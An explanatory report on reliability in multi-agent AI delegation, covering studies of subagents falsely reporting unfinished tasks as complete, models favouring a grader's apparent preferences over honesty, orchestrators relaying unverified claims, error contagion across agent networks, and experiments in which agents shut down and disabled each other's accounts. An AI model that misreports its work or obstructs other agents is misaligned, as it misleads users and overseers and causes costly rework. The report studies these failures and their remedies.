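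| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed would earn reward. This supports the idea that training can teach a model to put its grader ahead of its developers. It doesn't show that released models overclaim for this reason, because neither version was a finished product and the test measured broken promises rather than false reports of completed work.

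The evidence on remedies is weaker. OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 always disclosed that a file did not exist, but it did not disclose a broken reading tool 62.5% of the time. The GPT-5.6 models, also trained after that change, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. If the training explains why GPT-5 always disclosed missing files, it seems to have had little effect on honesty about other kinds of failure.

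Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes the same tendency, based on months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and calls it "apparent-success-seeking". On large tasks, Opus 4.5 would skip the parts that were hard to check and then list its achievements at length. When asked whether it had followed the full instructions, it would usually say at once that it had not, so it had left out information that was available to it. Greenblatt doubts that this is deliberate lying and suspects a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning, but marks these explanations as guesses. The observations are one user's impressions of unusually hard, long-running work.

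Some causes lie in the request, and these are easier to test. Many of the tasks set by Guo and colleagues required a fixed answer format, such as one letter from a list, which left agents no way to report that a file would not open. Removing this requirement cut the rate of unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Orchestrators often require structured answers from subagents because software can process them easily, so adding a field for problems seems sensible. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but 25% to 50% of the answers still did not mention the failure. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat error messages as minor obstacles because nothing in the system marks them as serious.

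An agent may also report completion because it has nothing left to do. Wang and colleagues removed a tool that an agent needed for its last step and told the agent that another system would handle that step. The task was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Many of these agents may have meant only that their own part was complete. That misunderstanding is easy to create in a delegation chain, because each subagent does only part of the task.

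Some false claims look like failures of attention. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and certified that it had checked the argument line by line. It appears to have recognised a familiar proof and described that instead of the one it was given.

On AppWorld, Advani found that agents falsely reported success in 88% of their failures at the easiest level and 70% at the hardest. The models are old, and the figures are shares of failures, not of all runs, but they suggest that the length and difficulty of tasks don't fully explain overclaiming.

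### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These studies count different things, so a single average rate of false reporting would mean very little.

| Study | What it counts | What makes a report false | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews | It denies the gap or leaves it out | 80.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with a broken reading tool | It leaves out the failure | 62.5% |
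| Advani, tau2-bench | Failed runs | It announces a completed action | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Failed runs with a recorded status | The status is "success" | 75.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports from real sessions | Any claim is false or unsupported | 37.24% |

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Advani's 75.8% for AppWorld is about twice the 37.24% from real sessions, but it counts only failed runs. On tau2-bench, where Advani also gives the number of successes, false success drops from 36% of failures to 6% of all runs. The OverclaimBench figure drops proportionally much less, from 80.4% to 55%, because most of its reviews were incomplete. The rate from real sessions also depends on how much agents write, since a report with more claims has more chances to contain a false one.

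An orchestrator needs yet another number, the chance that a task is unfinished when the subagent reports that it is done. If f is the share of tasks the subagent fails to finish and m is the share of those failures that it reports as done, and if it reports every finished task as done, then:

false share of "done" reports = (f × m) ÷ (f × m + 1 − f)

On tau2-bench this comes to about 7%. On OverclaimBench it is about 53%, counting only explicit claims of a complete review. The difference has as much to do with how often agents finish their tasks as with how they report. Suppose a subagent reports 80% of its failures as done. If it fails to finish half of its tasks, 44% of its "done" reports are false. If it fails to finish 5% of them, only 4% of its "done" reports are false, even though it still reports 80% of its failures as done.

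## How false progress reports become late rework

When a subagent reports unfinished work as done, someone still has to finish it. But the task list shows it as complete, so other agents start to rely on it. The gap surfaces when one of them needs the missing part, and by then it usually takes more work to fill.

Project researchers call this pattern the rework cycle. Rework is work that has to be redone because someone found a flaw after it was counted as finished. Kenneth Cooper, a consultant, first modeled the cycle for a ship design project at the contractor Litton and published the model in 1980. The model uses system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities build up and drain away over time. *System dynamics applied to project management* (Lyneis and Ford, 2007) counts project management among the method's most successful uses.

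### Four pools of work

*The rework cycle* (Cooper, 1993) sorts tasks into four pools, rather than the two in an ordinary plan, to do and done.

| Pool | What it holds | How work leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Work to be done | Tasks nobody has attempted | Someone does the task, rightly or wrongly |
| Undiscovered rework | Flawed tasks that count as finished | Someone finds the flaw |
| Known rework | Flawed tasks waiting for repair | Someone redoes the task, rightly or wrongly |
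| Work really done | Correct tasks | It stays there |

Quality, in this model, is the share of attempted tasks that come out right. Repairs can go wrong too, so some tasks pass through the cycle several times. Progress reports mislead because nobody can tell undiscovered rework from finished work:

reported progress = (work really done + undiscovered rework) ÷ all tasks

true progress = work really done ÷ all tasks

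Suppose a project has 100 equal tasks and a quality of 80%, and flaws come to light only at the end of each round of work. On average, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Tasks attempted | Right | Flawed | True progress | Total effort so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 96% | 120 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 99.2% | 124 |

Reported progress reaches 100% at the end of the first round, when true progress is 80%. The total effort approaches 125 tasks' worth:

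total effort = number of tasks ÷ quality = 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125

At 95% quality the total would be about 105, and at 50% it would be 200. According to Cooper, rework can account for most of the work on complex development projects, which in this formula would require quality below 50%. Quality can fall that low without much carelessness, because a task that faithfully builds on flawed earlier work also counts as flawed.

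Cooper also warns that a project may report 90% completion when it is really 70% complete. In a 100-task plan, a manager who believed the report would expect another 10 tasks' worth of work, but 30 tasks still need doing or redoing. If 70 of the first 90 tasks were done correctly and quality stays the same, those 30 will take about 39 tasks' worth of effort.

Cooper, whose firm sold this kind of analysis, reports applying the model accurately to more than sixty projects. The arithmetic holds even if that record is overstated.

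### What late discovery costs

The total of 125 applies if each flaw spoils only its own task. When other tasks depend on the flawed one, the amount of rework grows with time.

Suppose the database agent in the six-task release stops after its planned 3 hours and reports that it is done, but it has left out the table that records refunds, which would take another hour. If the server agent checks for that table before starting, it will find the table missing. The database agent then adds it, and the release is one hour late.

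If the server agent doesn't check, it guesses how the database will record refunds and writes its code around the guess. The project seems on schedule until the integration agent, halfway through its work, tries to process a refund. Half of the server code might then need rewriting, and integration would have to start again. If the integration agent misses the gap too, the gap may not surface until the end of testing.

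| When the gap surfaces | Missing database work (hours) | Server code redone (hours) | Integration and testing redone (hours) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff to server code, hour 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Hour 13 |
| Halfway through integration, hour 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Hour 16 |
| End of testing, hour 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Hour 18 |

The missing database work would have taken an hour even if the report at hour 5 had been honest. Finding out late added the other 3 or 5 hours.

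The task list doesn't show this problem. At hour 9, it lists 14 of the 17 planned hours of work, or 82%, as complete. But the database actually needed 4 hours, and half of the server code is useless, so only 12 of the 18 hours of work required, or 67%, are sound.

Some flaws are easy to fix even when found late. If no other task used refunds, adding the table would take about an hour whenever someone noticed it was missing. But Cooper observes that most rework is discovered during later tasks and tests, sometimes after months or years, and that work built on the error then enters its own rework cycle. This multiplying effect is stronger when tasks run in parallel on a tight schedule, as they often do under orchestrators.

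### Projects that stall near the end

Late discovery of problems can produce the 90% syndrome, in which a project reaches about 90% completion on schedule, stalls, and finishes after roughly twice the planned time. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes a company whose products took 225% of the planned time on average, and where a manager said that estimates could be off by the length of a whole project.

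They followed two chip projects at a semiconductor company, under the code names Python and Rattlesnake.

| | Python | Rattlesnake |
|---|---|---|
| Planned finish | Week 39 | Week 34 |
| Progress at the planned finish | 73% | 79% |
| Actual finish | Week 69 | Week 81 |

After its deadline, Python's progress slowed from 1.8% a week to 0.9%. At the earlier pace, it would have finished around week 54. Rattlesnake's plan assumed that work would pass through each phase once. But tests on the first prototype exposed major design problems, and tests on the second exposed more.

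Ford and Sterman built a simulation in which each phase of a project passes work to later phases, which return whatever they find faulty. The team that finds a flaw has to work out the problem with the team that introduced it before anyone can repair it. Delegating agents face a similar delay. By the time the integration agent finds that the refund table is missing, the subagent that built the database may have finished its run. The orchestrator then has to resume that subagent or brief a new one, and the new brief can also go wrong.

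The simulation also tested how much phases should overlap. Increasing the overlap by 50% from Python's actual arrangement reduced the simulated duration by 22%, but a further 50% increase reduced it by only 6% more. The first increase raised the share of flawed work in the finished product from 5% to 6.7%.

Surprisingly, it also reduced the total work, from 155% of the project's scope to 127%. Ford and Sterman explain that with more overlap, flaws travel further before anyone finds them, so each repair loop is longer. Presumably, this means fewer loops take place. So late discovery doesn't always lead to extra work, because some flaws reach the customer instead.

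### Why people keep problems quiet

A flaw can stay undiscovered because nobody has noticed it, or because the people who noticed have kept quiet. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) is named after the weekly meetings of team leaders at a defence contractor. Each leader hid that their part was behind schedule and hoped that someone else would have to admit a delay first. The schedule would then slip for everyone, and the others could catch up without blame.

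Some people kept quiet about problems for more mundane reasons. Design engineers at an electronics company put off revealing problems because each one required time-consuming paperwork. A manager at a car company described a rule against telling anyone about a problem before you had the solution.

Ford and Sterman compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all betray than if all cooperate. A manager who exposes other teams' problems gains time but invites retaliation. If everyone is open about problems, the schedule slips and everyone takes the blame. Staying silent together is safer, especially for people who expect to work with each other again. In most such games, cooperation should be encouraged, but here the players cooperate by hiding problems from the company.

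To estimate the cost, Ford and Sterman simulated Python with different amounts of concealment in its first three phases.

| | Staff reveal every flaw they find | Staff hide every flaw they find |
|---|---|---|
| Finish (planned for week 39) | About week 62 | About week 77 |
| Total work, relative to the project's scope | 134% | 200% |
| Flawed work in the finished product | Under 1% | 6.8% |

The simulated project finished 23 weeks late even with complete openness. Concealing known problems added another 15 weeks, so honesty would have removed less than half of the total delay. The rest came from undiscovered flaws, the time needed to repair them and an optimistic plan.

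Concealment also removed much of the benefit of overlap. Increasing overlap by 50% saved almost 30 weeks when staff hid nothing, but only 11 when they hid everything. If the same holds for agents, an orchestrator that starts tasks early to save time could lose more time to false reports than one that runs them in sequence.

The simulation assumed that the final test phase catches every error it can and reports all of them. Flawed work still reached the customer because tests can't detect some mistakes in the product definition. In those cases, the product matches a specification that doesn't describe what the customer wanted, as with the misread tax rule in the release.

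These results depend on a guess that staff hid half of the problems they found. Ford and Sterman made this estimate so that their model would reproduce Python's history. Their interviews suggested the real share was often higher, but nobody measured it, so the close match between the simulation and the real project is weak evidence for the estimate.

### How far status reports can be trusted

Software projects provide separate evidence on biased reporting. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes CONFIRM, a failed $125 million project to build a reservation system for a group of hotel and car-rental companies. Senior managers said that employees had not told them the project's true status in time.

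They also summarise a 2007 study by Snow, Keil and Wallace, which suggests that managers bias about 40% of status reports on high-risk projects towards optimism and about 20% towards pessimism. These figures come from a simulation that drew on a few risk experts and 56 project managers, not from comparing real reports with the true state of projects.

*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) distinguishes two reasons a report may be wrong. A manager can misjudge the project's status (error) or describe it as better than they believe it is (bias). In the paper's model, error and bias together could produce very large differences between true and reported status, and the amount of bias strongly affected the result.

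A subagent that wrongly believes a review is complete needs better information about its own work, but a subagent whose records show that the review is incomplete needs a reason to say so or a place in the report to do it.

People may not speak up even when they know a project is in danger. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) studied reluctance to report bad news in an experiment that varied how much harm a project's failure would do. Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* and found that people who saw a project as riskier were not necessarily more likely to think someone should report its status.

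Audits can also make reporting worse. Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people who worked on nine IT projects in one US state or who received reports about them. An oversight board, which also sponsored the research, audited all nine projects and could stop their funding. On some projects, the team thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the reporting worse. The interviews show how this cycle can develop but not how common it is.

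### Which causes carry over to agents

In Ford and Sterman's model, concealing a flaw has the same effect as missing it during inspection. Either way, the task counts as finished, and the delay depends on when someone finds the flaw. The six-task release is equally late whether the database agent forgot the refund table, never noticed that it needed one, or knowingly left it out.

This part of the theory is arithmetic, so it also applies to agents. The measurements, such as weeks lost or the share of biased reports, come from human projects and are not estimates for agents.

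The human motives for false reporting apply less well to subagents. Managers in the liar's club feared for their jobs and their standing with colleagues, but a subagent has no career to protect and often never deals with the same agents again. It also has no memory of earlier audits unless its developers provide one, so the cycle of distrust that Keil and colleagues describe has no obvious counterpart.

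A subagent's false report may be worse than an engineer's in one respect, because most subagents have no chance to catch up afterward. An engineer who hides a problem knows about it and may be fixing it. A subagent typically stops working when it sends its final report, so nobody is fixing the problem, and often no other agent knows it exists.

The most likely cause of false progress reports is training that rewards the appearance of success. Smyth and colleagues add that reinforcement learning often gives one score to a whole run, so a misleading report can be rewarded if the rest of the run went well. As tasks get more tedious, finishing them takes more effort, but claiming to have finished them still takes little.

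Ford and Sterman describe concealment as rational for each manager but irrational for the organisation. Agents could end up in the same position even without fear or loyalty. If training scores a subagent only on its own part, the subagent isn't penalised for the hours that the server and integration agents lose to a table it left out. This is a prediction from the incentives, and confirming it would require an experiment that varied them.

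### Warnings that disappear between layers

Honest subagents solve only part of the problem, because their warnings still have to reach someone who can act on them. Suppose the database agent does mention the missing refund table. A subplanner summarises its report for the root planner, which writes a summary for the user. Either planner might leave the warning out.

If each layer of summary keeps a warning with probability s, independently of the others, the product rule applies again, and after n layers:

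chance that the warning arrives = sⁿ

The percentages below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Chance that each layer keeps the warning | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

Now suppose 6 of 20 subagents leave their work unfinished and 3 of those 6 report it. If the reports pass through two layers that each keep 80% of warnings, an average of 1.9 reach the user, who learns of about two of the six gaps.

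Real summaries won't follow the formula exactly. A warning prominent enough to survive the first summary may be more likely to survive the next, in which case the formula would underestimate its chances. But a planner that condenses twenty reports into one page has little room for each warning, so s may fall as teams grow. A warning can also survive in a weaker form, such as "minor database work remains", which gives the reader no reason to hold back the server code.

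When agents summarize reports for the layer above, a claim of success is easier to keep than a caveat, because "done" is short and leaves a planner nothing to follow up. Each layer can therefore make the project look healthier than the layer below reported, even if every agent only meant to be brief.

In Smyth and colleagues' delegation experiment, Claude models disclosed the gaps in incomplete reviews less often when they had to delegate. Lost warnings could help explain this, but the subagents may not have reported the gaps in the first place, or the two sets of incomplete reviews may have differed in other ways. The GPT models hardly ever disclosed gaps under either instruction, so they had few warnings to lose.

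Software could keep known gaps from being dropped by copying the list of them unchanged from report to report, so that no agent has to decide which ones are worth repeating. This would preserve only the gaps that subagents write down.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges the opposite failure: as an orchestrator, the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. The acknowledgement came from a review in which another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, compared a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions.

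In its review, Mythos 5 noted that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it orchestrates other agents, even though internal reports and preliminary measurements had pointed to the problem. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to analyse multi-agent settings. The card doesn't describe the measurements or estimate how often this behaviour leaves users with unverified claims.

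The same card reports that Opus 5 discloses its own bad or lazy behaviour substantially more readily. A later Anthropic card finds that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. Both changes should lead more subagents to admit gaps in their work, but they would help a user less if the orchestrator left those admissions out of its summary.

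## How the shape of the delegation network changes the spread of errors

A warning can get lost at each layer of summary, so the arrangement of agents affects what information reaches the orchestrator. It also affects how far a wrong result can spread and which agents have a chance to stop it.

Most systems use one of five arrangements, or a mixture of them. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. In the second arrangement, an orchestrator exchanges messages directly with each of its subagents. A tree adds subplanners between the orchestrator and the workers, as in Cursor's browser project. Independent agents never see each other's work, and a final step joins their outputs. In the fifth, every agent reads what all the others write. The table compares the five arrangements for seven agents with one task each.

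| Arrangement | Other tasks that one error can reach | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6 from the first agent, none from the last | Each later agent |
| Orchestrator with six subagents | 6 from the orchestrator; 1 from a subagent, or 6 if the orchestrator repeats the error in later briefs | The orchestrator |
| Tree with two subplanners and four workers | 6 from the orchestrator; 2 from a worker, or 6 if the planners repeat the error | Each planner above the worker |
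| Six independent agents and one that joins their outputs | 1 | Only the agent that joins the outputs |
| Everyone reads everyone | 6 from any agent | Each reader, but only for itself |

When an orchestrator delegates to workers, an error spreads much further if it starts with the orchestrator. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in two such systems. The infection rate was 100% in both when the error started with the orchestrator, but only 9.7% and 15.9% when it started with a worker. An orchestrator is therefore well placed to contain its workers' errors, but it has no agent above it to catch its own.

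Reach also understates the harm when the final product needs every part to be right. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the agents in a tree do different subtasks, so extra branches don't protect against errors the way extra components can in a circuit built from unreliable parts. In such a circuit, several components do the same calculation, so good copies can make up for a bad one. If 16 workers in a tree are each right 95% of the time, independently, all 16 are right in only 44% of runs, even though no worker's error can spread to another.

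A second route for the same information provides some protection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compared three arrangements under communication faults, such as a message that never arrives. Sequential and hierarchical teams failed in about 95% of matched runs. Flat teams, in which a fault could hit one route and leave another intact, failed in 32%. The advantage was small when the fault occurred before the second route had received the evidence.

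The flat arrangement didn't help much with silent failures, though. They made up 52% of its failures, compared with 18% to 19% in the other two arrangements. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates shows that about 17% or 18% of runs failed silently in all three arrangements. The second route mostly prevented failures that would have raised an alarm anyway.

The shape of the network may also affect which kinds of errors occur. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) sorted recorded failures using the MAST taxonomy and found a strong association between failure type and topology. Layered pipelines tended to lose information as it passed down the layers. In centralized systems, the orchestrator's criteria for a correct result drifted away from those of its workers. Agents that shared a pool of messages tended to drift from the specification or contradict themselves. MAST's original runs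 came from only seven systems, so some of these differences may be due to the particular systems rather than their topologies.

### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four team designs across nine models and six benchmarks, for 260 configurations. The independent design had three agents and a final step that only joined their outputs together. The centralized design had an orchestrator and three subagents, and the decentralized design had three agents that debated. The hybrid design had an orchestrator and allowed some messages between its subagents. All the designs had the same total reasoning budget, so a team had to divide among its agents what a single agent could use alone.

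The study is best known for its finding that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2. This cannot mean that they fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agents already failed on 53% of tasks.

The figure is a trace-level estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. The ratio of failure rates, which Kim and colleagues call task-level amplification, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For most designs, the ratio is even lower when calculated from the paper's average success rates.

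| Design | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents exchange no messages, so an error by one can spoil the combined output but can't mislead the other two. The paper reports zero coordination failures for independent systems, but it encourages the misreading by describing mistakes in them that "cascade to the final output".

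The trace-level estimate also did not predict performance well. In a regression that included the other measures of coordination, neither its effect (p = 0.66) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.33) was statistically significant. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.02), but not after correcting for testing 19 coefficients. Each design also had the same estimate for all benchmarks, so the regression included only five different values.

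The paper's counts of specific errors are more informative about what an orchestrator or a debate can catch.

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numbers drift by more than 5% | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omits something established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
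| Coordination failure | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

An orchestrator that compared its subagents' results removed many omissions and contradictions. Yet centralized teams completed no more tasks than single agents on average. They took nearly four times as many turns, and under a fixed budget, coordination left less effort for the task. The hybrid design had the most channels between agents and the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4%.

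### Work that divides well and work that doesn't

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
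| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

The financial questions could be split into parts that agents could start without each other's results. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. With an orchestrator to combine the findings, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

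In the planning tasks, agents had to craft objects in Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. A centralized team split the task among three agents, giving the recipe to one and the inventory to another. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

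Errors that spread between agents can't explain most of this loss, because the independent design lost the most, with success down to 17.0%, and its agents couldn't pass errors to each other. A divided budget and redundant work are more likely causes. Giving a team more computing than a single agent might therefore reduce the loss, though the team would still gain little from splitting work that has to happen in order.

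Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the coefficient for shrinking gains fails their test for clustered data (p = 0.105). The coefficient that passes (p = 0.004) only shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The rule did match 94% of cases on two of the benchmarks. But when the researchers used their full equation to choose a design for three newer models, the result was the hybrid every time, and the hybrid was never the best.

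### Errors as a contagion

Xie and colleagues treat an error as something agents catch from each other. Their model follows the chance that each agent has adopted one particular false claim, using two rates. The adoption rate, β, is the chance that a message containing the claim persuades an agent that reads it. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it in the next round. If s is the chance that an agent has adopted the claim:

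next s = s × (1 − δ) + (1 − s) × chance that at least one message persuades it

If an agent reads messages from several others, and each gets one independent attempt to persuade it:

chance that at least one message persuades it = 1 − (1 − β × s₁) × (1 − β × s₂) × …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the chances that the senders have adopted the claim. Under this formula, repetition makes a reader much more likely to adopt it. With an adoption rate of 0.37, a reader adopts the claim 37% of the time after hearing it from one sender and 84% of the time after hearing it from four.

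Xie and colleagues estimated the rates by running groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 runs of each arrangement. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained it.

| Arrangement | Adoption rate | Recovery rate | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with subagents | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
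| Chain with some links backwards | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but each fit uses two adjustable rates to match only four points. A codeword is also a poor stand-in for a mistake, because agents can copy it without believing anything. Since it isn't false, they also have no reason to correct it, which may be why the recovery rates are close to zero.

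Another of their experiments used a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of six widely used agent frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, and in the sixth, 89.2% did. Including a reviewer in some of these teams did not reliably stop the spread. However, these results are close to a worst case, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which an agent has little reason to doubt.

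### Why the threshold fails for one-way pipelines

Xie and colleagues use the model to predict whether a small error will grow. While few agents have adopted the claim, the number of infected agents changes by roughly the same factor each round:

growth factor = 1 − δ + β × λ

The error grows if β × λ is larger than δ. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 elsewhere. It measures how fast the number of possible routes through the network multiplies as the routes get longer. For five agents who all read each other, λ is 4, because every route can continue to any of four other agents. For an orchestrator with four subagents, λ is 2. With the fitted rates, an error should at first grow by a factor of about 2.5 per round in the first network and 2.3 in the second.

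λ is zero for any network without loops, including a one-way chain. Raising the matrix to the power k gives a table that counts the routes with k arrows. Without loops, no route can visit the same agent twice, so a network of n agents has no route with n arrows, and the nth power of the matrix contains only zeros. For any eigenvalue λ of the matrix, λⁿ is an eigenvalue of the nth power, so λⁿ is zero and therefore λ is too.

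The six-task release is such a network. Its longest route, from the specification to testing, has four arrows, and no arrow leads back. The threshold would therefore classify any error in the release as one that dies out, even the misread tax rule that spoils all six tasks.

Xie and colleagues' results show the same problem. In their one-way chain, the growth factor is 0.995, which predicts a slow decline, yet 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword. The formula describes growth that can continue over many rounds, but an error in a one-way chain can reach every agent once and then stops spreading. A better measure for a single pass through a chain is the chance that the error survives every handoff. At an adoption rate of 0.92, it survives four handoffs 72% of the time.

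Whether a delegating system has loops depends on how the orchestrator uses results. If it briefs each subagent once and then combines the answers, planning and combining are separate tasks, so no error can pass through the same task twice. If it includes one subagent's findings in the next round of briefs, the system has a loop and the threshold becomes relevant.

Even then, a larger eigenvalue need not mean more errors. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gave a small model a 12-step task that involved tracking a changing state, and compared a chain, a star (one central agent linked to the rest) and a mesh in which agents deliberated as peers. Arrangements with larger eigenvalues accumulated less error, apparently because the star and the mesh combined several agents' answers, which averaged out some mistakes. With only three arrangements, the pattern could be a coincidence,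 but the contagion model does leave out the fact that the links that carry errors also let agents correct each other. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines mathematically when a network of a given size can be reliable and still keep errors below the threshold for spreading.

The model was more useful for measuring a defence that Xie and colleagues built, software that sits between agents and splits each message into single claims. It releases claims that follow from a record of confirmed facts and sends claims that contradict the record back to the agent for correction. Depending on the setting, it forwards uncertain claims with a warning label or checks them first.

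In one system with an orchestrator, the defence's strictest setting lowered the fitted adoption rate from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents infected at the end fell from 80% to 4%. The system was still above the threshold with the defence, because the fitted recovery rate was then zero. By the formula, the error was still growing by about 7% a round, but the job ended before it could spread far. For a job with a fixed end, it is more useful for a developer to know how fast an error spreads than whether the system is above the threshold.

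Across all tests of the defence, 89% to 94% of final outputs were free of the planted claim, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 21,000 for the fastest setting and 13,000 for self-review. In a separate test, the researchers removed the defence's ability to block messages, and the share of outputs free of the claim dropped to 3.1%, barely above the 2.2% without any defence. The defence could consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so it may do worse where no trusted reference exists.

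### When agents depend on each other's work

The contagion model leaves out mistakes that arise from coordination, such as two agents changing the same file in incompatible ways. The groups in Anthropic's game-building experiment of August 2026 faced this problem. Each had 10 to 80 agents, 12 hours to work, a discussion forum and a shared code repository.

Groups of 80 agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them into the shared code. Many changes conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because they kept to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

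Anthropic also varied the instructions. One version named a chief executive whose assignments every other agent had to follow, and another prescribed the types of teams to form. Neither made much difference, and all the resulting games were bad. This suggests that telling agents to form a hierarchy doesn't do much by itself, though Anthropic didn't test software that controls who can message whom.

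Open discussion can also fail to spread a correct fact. In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and these combined favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than random guessing. An orchestrator that collected every agent's facts before anyone proposed an answer might avoid some of these errors, if the agents reported them.

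Contradictory assignments caused the most dramatic failures. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs and disabled each other's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the two oldest models ended by force or never settled. An orchestrator could accidentally create the same conflict by giving two subagents overlapping tasks, and subagents that can't see each other's briefs have no easy way to recognise the cause.

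Agents whose work doesn't overlap avoid these problems. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, 45 coordinating agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the coordinating agents' finds lay outside the areas where the independent agents had been told to look. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both found more flaws than either alone.

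### One agent or several

If handoffs lose information, the simplest remedy is to have fewer of them. Anthropic recommends starting with a single agent. It reports that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. In one of its experiments, agents assigned to plan, implement, test and review used more tokens coordinating than doing the work.

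It advises dividing work by the information each part needs rather than by type of activity. Planning, writing and testing the same feature require the same background, so one agent should usually do all three. Research on two separate markets can go to two agents, because neither needs what the other has read.

The six-task release has six handoffs if a different agent does each task. If one agent instead takes the specification, database, server code, integration and testing, and a second builds the interface, only two handoffs remain. The release still comes at hour 12, because the first agent's five tasks had to happen in sequence anyway. If each handoff has a 3% chance of distorting something important, the share of releases without such a distortion rises from 83% to 94%.

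Giving the interface to the first agent as well would remove the last two handoffs, but the release would take 17 hours. Merging parallel branches can lengthen the planned schedule, but merging tasks along the critical path does not.

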